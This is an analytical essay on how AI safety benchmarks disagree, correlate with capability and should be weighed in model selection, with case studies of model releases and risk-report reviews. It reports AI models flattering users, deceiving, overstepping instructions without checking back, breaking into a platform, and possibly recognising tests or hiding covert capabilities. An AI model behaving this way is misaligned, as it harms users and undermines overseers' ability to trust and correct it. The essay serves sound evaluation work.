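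The eight other partial correlations do not show that the scores are uninformative, because a panel of this size can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. R-Judge and InjecAgent could still be moderately correlated with any of the outside measures.

The capability row suggests that stronger models succeed at more tasks but also blackmail and leak more often. When Wang and colleagues added 19 newer models to check the link between capability and blackmail or leaks, the correlation weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, and the intervals for both values include zero. Models of similar capability also behaved very differently. On a scale where 1 means no blackmail or leaks, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. A buyer therefore could not have inferred this kind of safety from a capability score.

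Five of the newer models also have usable results on R-Judge, but Wang and colleagues ran none of them on InjecAgent or AgentHarm. The 18-model comparison therefore covers only models from 2024–25 and provides no evidence about the models now on sale.

### Low agreement among twelve newer models

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared twelve more recent models on the benchmarks AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench. AgentDojo, like InjecAgent, tests prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks legal, ethical or safety rules to reach a performance target. These scores are rates of unsafe behaviour, so higher is worse.

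| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | none | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo. It clearly did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on the first two and better on the third, since their 95% intervals are far apart on all three benchmarks.

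Li and colleagues measured agreement among the benchmarks with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if the models' average ranks are all equal. For the 11 models with complete results, they report a *W* of 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), which they consider consistent with the benchmarks measuring "independent safety dimensions". The data are consistent with that conclusion but too weak to support it.

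With *m* benchmarks and no ties, *W* is related to the average Spearman's rho between pairs of benchmarks by

average rho = (*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1).

Four unrelated rankings have an average rho of about zero, which corresponds to a *W* of 0.25. A *W* of 0.10 corresponds to an average rho of −0.20, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than unrelated rankings usually do. (Recalculating *W* from the published, rounded scores with the standard correction for ties gives about 0.19, which is also below 0.25.)

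A low *W* can also occur when benchmarks share a dimension but rank models in opposite directions along it, so *W* alone cannot distinguish these benchmarks from independent ones. AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench had a Kendall's tau-b of −0.53, the strongest association of any pair, though it was not significant after correction for six comparisons. Reversing only AgentDojo's order raises *W* from 0.19 to 0.56. This reversal was chosen after seeing the data, so it illustrates how direction affects *W* but is not a fair test of agreement.

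InjecAgent adds almost nothing to the comparison because ten of the 11 models are tied at 0.00. With only 11 models, correlations between benchmarks are also imprecise. An observed correlation of zero would have a 95% interval from about −0.60 to 0.60.

The scores on two tests of prompt injection are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that safety benchmarks measure independent dimensions of risk. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have an attack success rate of 1.00 on AgentDojo and 0.00 on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks are supposed to measure the same weakness. Li and colleagues attribute the 1.00 to capable agents that follow every instruction, including planted ones. They note that the ranking was similar in four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, with a tau-b of 0.76 to 0.92. But a fault in the harness, or a score read in the wrong direction, would affect every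 workplace in the same way. An evaluator should read some of the transcripts before accepting these scores for the strongest models.

Li and colleagues' results are good evidence that a developer shouldn't replace one of these scores with another. Determining whether the benchmarks measure independent properties would require more models, benchmarks on which few models tie, and at least two tests of each risk.

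### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers earlier worried that safety benchmarks agreed too closely with capability benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the first principal component of twelve capability benchmarks. They then correlated this score with the models' results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher is safer.

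| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
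| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated 0.68 with each other on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, and Ren, Basart and colleagues called the resulting danger "safetywashing". A developer could train a larger model and present its higher ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores as progress on safety. A buyer who already knew the capability ranking would learn little from a safety ranking that matched it.

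When a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, the property it measures will probably improve as models get stronger, with or without safety research. That property can still be valuable, since users benefit from models that avoid misconceptions. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also be unrelated to capability.

A safety benchmark's correlation with capability can come from its scoring rule. Ren, Basart and colleagues used two metrics on the same questions to measure calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, but the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a second term, the average of *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of answers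 that are correct at each level of confidence. If one model always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and another always states 60% and is right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But the second term is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the other, so the Brier score favours the more accurate model.

Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge's correlation with MMLU also depends on the metric. It was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but 0.16 for specificity. So whether a safety benchmark is a capability test may depend on which metric is calculated from the same results.

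The correlation between safety and capability can also change with the set of models tested. In the 2024 study, more capable models were somewhat worse at resisting attempts to get past their safeguards, with correlations from −0.28 to −0.43. Wang and colleagues' measure of this resistance correlated +0.08 with capability in their original panel and +0.34 in a panel of 41 models that included newer releases. The two studies used different tests, so their results don't prove that the correlation changed over time. The results do support the 2024 study's recommendation that developers recheck these correlations as training methods change.

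Li and colleagues describe capability distorting safety scores in the opposite way, where an agent that fails at everything may look safe. This can happen on 24 of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks in their survey, which report only safety and not whether the agent can do useful work.

### Honesty and accuracy

Truthfulness benchmarks show most clearly how a capability can be mistaken for a safety property. A model that knows more makes fewer false statements, even if it is just as willing to lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate accuracy from honesty.

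Each MASK item concerns a factual claim with a known answer. The evaluator asks the model about it several times in neutral terms to establish what the model believes. In a separate conversation, the evaluator gives the model a reason to say something false, such as an instruction to defend a company's public image. Another AI model extracts the position taken in each reply. The tested model is accurate when its belief matches the truth, and it lies when its statement under pressure differs from its belief. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of items on which it lies. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic verdicts matched their labels 86.4% of the time.

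Across 27 models, training compute correlated 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. The two measures therefore ranked the models very differently, and models trained with more compute tended to be less honest.

Part of the negative correlation could come from the scoring. A model with no consistent belief about a claim cannot lie about it, and the honesty score counts such items in its favour. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues found that larger models answer the neutral questions more consistently. Suppose a small model has a clear belief on 60% of the items and a large one on 90%, and both contradict their beliefs 40% of the time. The small model lies on 24% of the items and the large one on 36%, so their honesty scores are 76% and 64%, although both are equally likely to lie when they have a clear belief. A second metric, normalised honesty, counts only items on which the model has a clear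 belief.

Newer models show that a highly capable model can also be honest. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private items, scores range from about 42% to 96%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82% with extended reasoning, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 95%. The top score has barely changed since September 2025, when Scale AI listed it as 96.1%, so the benchmark has little room left to separate the most honest models.

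Other evaluators also find large gaps in honesty that capability doesn't explain. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3%, compared with around 45% for the other models it covers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that honesty differs even among models of similar size and accuracy. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews results for seven newer models. It reports that most still follow the old pattern, but two are near the top for accuracy and much more honest than their training computation would predict. Training choices seem more likely than scale to explain these differences.

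There is little evidence yet on how MASK scores relate to behavior outside question-and-answer tests. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared twelve models' MASK scores with their success as impostors in a social deception game and found no significant relationship. However, twelve models are too few to detect a moderate relationship, and success in the game depends on skill at deceiving as well as willingness to deceive. The result therefore neither supports nor undermines MASK as a measure of honesty.

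### Different harms or a loose concept

Wang and colleagues expect safety benchmarks to disagree because the benchmarks test different behaviours, and they don't consider the disagreement a fault in any benchmark. This argument accounts well for the contrast between R-Judge, which tests whether a model recognises danger in another agent's record, and AgentHarm, which tests whether it refuses a harmful task. The correlation of 0.72 shows that two tests of the same behaviour can agree.

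Differences in the harms tested account less well for disagreement between tests of the same risk, such as the two injection benchmarks. They also cannot fully explain the weak agreement among benchmarks with the same safety label, or the rankings that moved when only the scorer changed, both described in earlier sections.

The more sceptical position is that "safety" is too loosely defined to support any ranking. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a review of 210 benchmarks. In safety engineering, risk depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but few of the benchmarks measure either. Of the 210, 79% rely mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. Most benchmarks (81%)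 test only for known risks with predetermined prompts, and 34% state which risks they leave out.

Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests in a self-harm category and 84.8% in a sexual content category. In a collection of real conversations, the two categories made up about 0.05% and 5.9% of requests. By the formula, the model would answer about 1 self-harm request and 900 sexual content requests in every 100,000 conversations. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.)

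These weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A refuses 99% of self-harm requests and 84% of sexual content requests, and model B refuses 90% of each. A has the higher average refusal rate, 91.5% to 90%. With the same request frequencies, these are the requests each model would answer per 100,000:

| | Self-harm | Sexual content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 949 | 949.5 |
| Model B | 5 | 593 | 598 |

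B now looks safer because it answers far fewer harmful requests in total. But it answers 4.5 more self-harm requests than A and 356 fewer sexual content requests, so A is safer if answering a self-harm request does more than about 79 times (356/4.5) as much harm as answering a sexual content request. As with the penalty for wrong answers, someone has to decide how the harms compare, and how often each kind of request comes up will differ between a children's app and a tool for programmers.

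Sceptics are therefore right to reject an overall safety ranking without stated weights, but they would be wrong to reject every ranking. Evaluators can test specific claims such as "completes fewer harmful tasks" and "contradicts its own beliefs less often under pressure", and both rankings can be correct even if the same model is first on one and last on the other.

Overall rankings are still common. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that ranks models by their average score on six tests of high-risk behaviour. Running every model on the same tests makes the comparison fairer, but a simple average counts a point on each test equally. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting capability, behaviour under attack and a developer's disclosures separately instead of combining them into one safety score. A buyer with the separate results can weight them to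 suit the intended use, which is impossible with only the average.

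## Choosing a model when safety and capability scores disagree

Some risks are too serious to trade for convenience, so a buyer choosing between models needs more than a set of weights. Consider a company that wants an AI agent to answer customers' emails and issue small refunds. It can choose a model in six steps:

1. State what the model will do and what harm it could cause.
2. Drop any model that is worse than another on every relevant measure.
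3. Separate the harms that need a limit from the costs that can be traded against benefits.
4. Test the remaining models against the limits, allowing for uncertainty.
5. Compare the models that pass on everything else that matters.
6. Confirm the choice on measures that played no part in it.

### From the intended use to a shortlist

The first step determines which scores matter. The agent will read emails from strangers and can look up customer records, so someone could trick it into revealing another customer's details. It could also break the company's rules by granting refunds too freely. A test of pathogen knowledge is barely relevant to this job.

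Suppose four models have the scores below. Capability is the percentage of test requests a model resolves, and safety is the percentage in which it follows the company's rules.

| Model | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 78 |
| C | 60 | 60 |
| D | 40 | 77 |

A and B each beat C on both measures, and B beats D on both, so the second step leaves A and B. D trails B by only one point on safety, which could be chance. But even if D were a few points safer than B, that would hardly make up for resolving 30 fewer requests in every 100.

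A buyer can wrongly rule out a model if the list of measures is incomplete. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's tests indicate that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, but its written reasoning is harder to monitor. A buyer who compared only capability and respect for restrictions would drop Sol, but one who reads a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour would have to keep both models under consideration.

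For the third step, a limit suits harms that are severe or hard to undo. The company can't take back a customer's leaked details, so it allows harmful responses to no more than 2% of the emails written to trick the agent. Staff can correct an excessive refund, so the company weighs rule-breaking on refunds against the requests a model resolves.

### Testing a limit

An observed rate below 2% does not show that the true rate is below 2%. The company needs a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the highest true rate that would still produce so few harmful responses at least 5% of the time. With *x* harmful responses to *n* emails, it is the value of *p* for which

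probability of *x* or fewer harmful responses, given *n* and *p* = 0.05.

The probability comes from the binomial distribution, which also describes coin tosses. A model passes only if its upper bound is below the limit.

| Harmful responses in 500 | Observed rate | Upper bound | Limit of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.3% | passes |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% | passes |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.1% | fails |
| 6 | 1.2% | 2.4% | fails |

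A model with 6 harmful responses may well be within the limit, but the test has not shown that it is. Whether to reject the model depends on where the burden of proof lies. If the company required good evidence that a model's rate exceeded 2% before rejecting it, it would reject only models with at least 16 harmful responses. A count between 5 and 15 is inconclusive. For a severe harm, it makes sense to require good evidence that the model meets the limit.

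A small test will then reject many acceptable models. A model with a true harmful-response rate of 1%, half of what the company allows, has only a 44% chance of passing with 500 emails. With 2,000 emails, the company could accept up to 29 harmful responses, and the same model would pass about 98% of the time. The company should therefore consider a larger test before giving up a useful model that narrowly fails.

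Showing that a model meets a very low limit requires a very large test. Even if the model gives no harmful responses, the test needs 149 emails for a limit of 2% and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. The emails also have to be independent, because 500 variations on ten tricks provide much less information than 500 different tricks.

Grading errors also matter. Suppose the grader misses a third of harmful responses and flags 2 of 500 responses as harmful. The upper bound on the detected rate is then 1.3%, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 1.9%, so the model only just passes.

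### Weighing the models that pass

Suppose A and B each give two harmful responses, so both pass. The company can now compare their other scores with a weighted sum. If *w* is the weight on capability, each model's total is

*w* × capability + (1 − *w*) × safety.

A leads B by 10 points on capability and trails it by 8 on safety. A therefore wins if 10*w* is greater than 8(1 − *w*), which means *w* must exceed 8/18, or about 0.44. Like the break-even penalty for wrong answers, this figure is the point where the company's choice changes, and it doesn't show which weight is right.

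The company can find the right weight by working out how much money a point on each score is worth. If it receives 10,000 requests a month like those in the test, A will resolve 1,000 more than B but break the rules in 800 more. Suppose each resolved request saves $4 of staff time and each broken rule costs $6 to fix. A then saves $4,000 more than B but costs $4,800 more in fixes, so B is better. A would be better if each broken rule cost less than $5 to fix.

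If each gap could be 3 points larger or smaller, the break-even weight could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.61. With equal weights, A leads by 75 to 74, but a small change in either gap could erase that lead. The company could reasonably treat the two models as tied and choose the cheaper one.

A weighted sum also lets capability make up for any amount of unsafe behaviour. With equal weights, a model that scores 100 on capability and 52 on safety would beat both A and B, even though it breaks the rules in nearly half of requests. Applying the limits first prevents this only for the harms they cover, so if the company would never accept such a model, it also needs a limit on rule-breaking.

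### A weaker model that changes the winner

Scores on different scales are hard to add, so people often rescale each measure from 0 for the lowest model on the list to 1 for the highest:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The table applies this rule with equal weights, first to A, B and C and then to all four models.

| Model | Capability, three models | Safety, three models | Average | Capability, four models | Safety, four models | Average |
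|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.56 | **0.78** | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | **0.88** |
| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| D | – | – | – | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

A leads when the list has three models. Adding D puts B ahead, although A and B haven't changed and D is worse than B on both measures. D's low capability score stretches the capability range from 20 points to 40, so each point of capability counts half as much. In terms of the original points, the weight on capability falls from 0.47 to 0.31, below the break-even value of 0.44.

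Dropping C and D first does not solve the problem. If only A and B are left, each gets a 1 on one measure and a 0 on the other, so they tie. They would tie even if B were safer by only a tenth of a point.

Decision researchers have argued about such reversals since 1983, when Belton and Gear's *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* criticised a popular method called the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP). In this method, people compare options in pairs on each criterion, and the comparisons produce scores that add up to 1. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) credits Belton and Gear with finding that adding or deleting a copy of one option can reverse the order of others.

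The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose model E scores 80 on capability and 30 on safety, and model F scores 40 and 62. If the company divides each score by the total for that measure and averages the results, F leads by 0.504 to 0.496. Then suppose a reseller offers F under a second name and the company lists it twice. The safety total rises from 92 to 154 and the capability total from 120 to 160, so each safety point loses more weight than each capability point. E now leads by 0.347 to 0.326. Leaderboards that list one model at several reasoning settings could have the same problem if they rescale scores this way.

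Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella point out that such reversals violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a choice between two options should not depend on a third. Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the best score instead of by the total. Adding a copy of an existing option then leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding an option that exceeds the best score can still change it. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) traces the start of a long debate to this proposal.

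Some defenders of the original method argue that a new option should sometimes change the ranking, for example when scarcity affects how much a criterion matters. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that the reversals do not invalidate the method, but that users must identify where it is suitable. The defence fails in the company's case because the cost of a wrong refund does not depend on how many weak models are on the list, so adding D should not affect the choice between A and B.

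*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* recommends adjusting the weights when the rescaling changes. Since D doubles the range of capability, the company should double the weight on rescaled capability relative to safety. The weights become two-thirds for capability and one-third for safety, and A leads again, by 0.85 to 0.83. A simpler approach is to fix the ends of each scale before looking at the candidates, or to work in dollars as above.

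### Picking the best of many versions

A developer may train many versions of a model and choose the one with the best safety score. That score will probably overstate the version's safety, because it was the highest partly by luck.

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 500 prompts each, and every version has a true harmful response rate of exactly 2%. Each version gives 10 harmful responses on average. A single version has less than a 3% chance of giving fewer than 5, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 43%. If the developer picks the version with the fewest harmful responses and tests it on 500 new prompts, it will still give 10 on average.

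When the versions really do differ, the winner is probably better than average, but by less than its score suggests. If true scores and noise are both normally distributed, the expected true score is

average + reliability × (observed score − average).

If the versions average 80 points, the best scores 90 and the reliability is 0.6, its expected true score is 86.

Retesting on new prompts from the same benchmark removes the effect of luck on the scores but doesn't fix the benchmark's faults. AgentHarm counts failed attempts as safe, so the version with the highest score may be incompetent rather than safe, and it would score just as well on new AgentHarm tasks. If a safety score has a correlation of only 0.4 with safety in actual use, a version that scores two standard deviations above average is expected to be 0.8 standard deviations above average in actual safety.

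The sixth step therefore requires a different kind of measure, such as running the chosen agent on several hundred real emails while staff check every reply before it goes out. If the agent does badly, the company can try the runner-up on the same emails, but those emails then become part of the selection process, so it should keep others in reserve for a final check.

### When a useful model fails a limit

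Rejecting a model has a downside too. Suppose the company's current model resolves 65% of requests, and a new one resolves 80% but fails the limit on leaks. If the company keeps the old model, it will resolve 1,500 fewer requests a month than it would with the new one.

The company could instead use the new model only for requests that do not require customer records, and give it no access to those records. If 60% of requests are of this kind, and the new model's advantage is the same for both kinds, the company would keep 900 of the 1,500 additional resolved requests a month. Alternatively, it could wait for the developer to fix the fault. A two-month delay would mean 3,000 fewer resolved requests, and the fixed model would have to pass a test on new emails, because a developer can train a model to pass on the old ones.

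The company should apply the same limit to the old model. If the old model gives 15 harmful responses in 500, keeping it is not a safe default, and the company may have to restrict both models.

AI developers have used all of these options. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but delayed certain larger runs further while it raised the safety and security standards for their training environment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses an example of restriction, a model Anthropic calls Model 2, which it has kept for internal use.

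Keeping a model inside the company may not remove the main danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that, for some kinds of misalignment, external use is less likely than internal use to cause catastrophic harm. A restriction helps only if it blocks the way the harm would happen. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different protections for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and defences against misuse after release.

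### Limits, trade-offs or neither

One argument for fixed limits is that the people a model harms are often not the people who benefit from it. A customer whose details leak gets nothing from the staff time the company saves. Setting a limit before testing also protects the decision from commercial pressure. A developer that has spent heavily on a model can always find a weighting of the scores that justifies releasing it, but it cannot easily explain away failing a test it announced in advance. OpenAI now applies such a rule internally, requiring a model to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use it.

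This protection lasts only as long as the developer keeps the limit. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute between Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Calvin complained, among other things, that Anthropic had given up its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful if the original limit was badly designed, but a limit that the developer can relax under pressure gives outsiders much less assurance.

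People who favour explicit trade-offs can reply that a limit is also a trade-off, with odd weights. Under the 2% limit, a drop from 2.1% to 1.9% decides whether a model is acceptable, while a further drop to 0.1% counts for nothing. The limit also leaves out what people lose when a developer rejects a model, which can include safety. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly harder than GPT-5.6 Sol to manipulate into breaking its safety rules. Rejecting Astra because its reasoning is harder to monitor would have left customers with a model that is easier to manipulate. If a developer publishes the weight it gives each score, others can dispute those weights.

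However, a trade-off requires someone to decide how much weight to give harms such as a leak of medical records, and the developer that chooses the weight usually earns the benefits. A weighted sum also ignores that capability can increase harm. Suppose one model oversteps its instructions in 1% of tasks, and its owner trusts it with 1,000 unsupervised tasks a month. A more capable model oversteps in only 0.8%, so its owner trusts it with 3,000. The first oversteps 10 times a month and the second 24 times, although the second has better scores for both safety and capability.

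A more sceptical view is that current scores support neither limits nor trade-offs without other evidence. An upper bound of 1.3% applies only to behaviour on the test. It gives no information about actual use if the model recognises that it is being tested, or if the test misses the behaviour that matters. METR (2026) raised both concerns when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The disagreement among safety benchmarks also supports this view, since a developer could pass or fail a model by choosing a different benchmark.

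But other evidence can be worse than scores. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk from automating AI research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the capability tests had become too easy to settle the question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found the conclusion inadequately supported, partly because METR's own research shows how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. A sceptic therefore has to specify which evidence would be enough, because otherwise the demand for more evidence can justify any decision, including a release.

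### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model was overly sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

Before the release, tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the metrics and the testers' impressions, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call".

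The A/B test was weak confirmation because it measured something close to what the training had rewarded. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for the user. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

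Neither a limit nor a trade-off would have helped OpenAI, because none of its release tests tracked sycophancy and the tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. A weighted sum of the available scores would have favoured the update. The case therefore supports the sceptical view that developers need evidence beyond their usual metrics. It also shows the value of stating the possible harms first. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and researchers had benchmarks for it, so OpenAI could have tested for it.

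One case can't show how much weight testers' impressions deserve in general. Testers may have had similar doubts about other updates that turned out well, and people rarely write reports about those. But in this case, a delay would have done little harm, because the existing version of GPT-4o worked and OpenAI could have kept it while finding out what was bothering the testers.

OpenAI has since committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. The commitment sets no numerical threshold, so it can cover problems that no benchmark measures, but outsiders will find it hard to check whether OpenAI has applied it consistently.

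### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI made the opposite choice and cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions.

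OpenAI seems to have applied a fixed limit, since it gave up a more capable model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. To judge whether the bar was strictly a fixed limit, an outsider would need to know whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results, and how far the model missed it compared with the margin of error.

A careful trade-off could have led to the same decision. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, so they missed only GPT-6.1's improvements over it, and not for long, because OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as useful as GPT-6.1 would have been, the decision delayed customers' access to a better model by about two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out.

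The potential harm was also larger because the model's main selling point was its performance on longer, unsupervised tasks. A person who approves each step can stop a model that exceeds its instructions, but people would have used GPT-6.1 without that check. Better performance on such tasks would not have compensated for the fault and could have made it more harmful. Restricting the model to supervised work might have reduced the risk, but it would have removed much of the reason to prefer it to GPT-6 Astra.

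Limits and trade-offs can therefore both justify shelving the model, so the case does not show which approach is better. The two approaches would conflict over a model that narrowly failed a limit but offered a large benefit with no good substitute.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work over safety concerns. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In its risk report from the same month, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low.

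Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

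Unlike a weighted sum, which always rewards greater capability, their reasoning counts it against a model, because limited capability is the main reason to think the risk is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says that Anthropic's argument also relies on the models lacking strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. The limitations Anthropic lists include that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

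An argument of this kind needs an upper bound on what a model can do, which a ranking does not provide and which can be hard to establish by testing. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and the tests could not set an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still judged, based partly on trends across earlier models and on information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

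METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. These findings are compatible, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. Neither Anthropic nor a critic has shown which side of the threshold the models are on, so the conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof, as it does for the model with 10 harmful responses in 500.

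The October review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked its argument and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The sceptical view fits this case best, since the judgement that risk was low depended on evidence about the model's capability as well as on alignment tests. If a successor had the same safety scores but was much more capable, the main reason for thinking the risk low would no longer apply, and Anthropic would need stronger evidence about the model's alignment or its safeguards.
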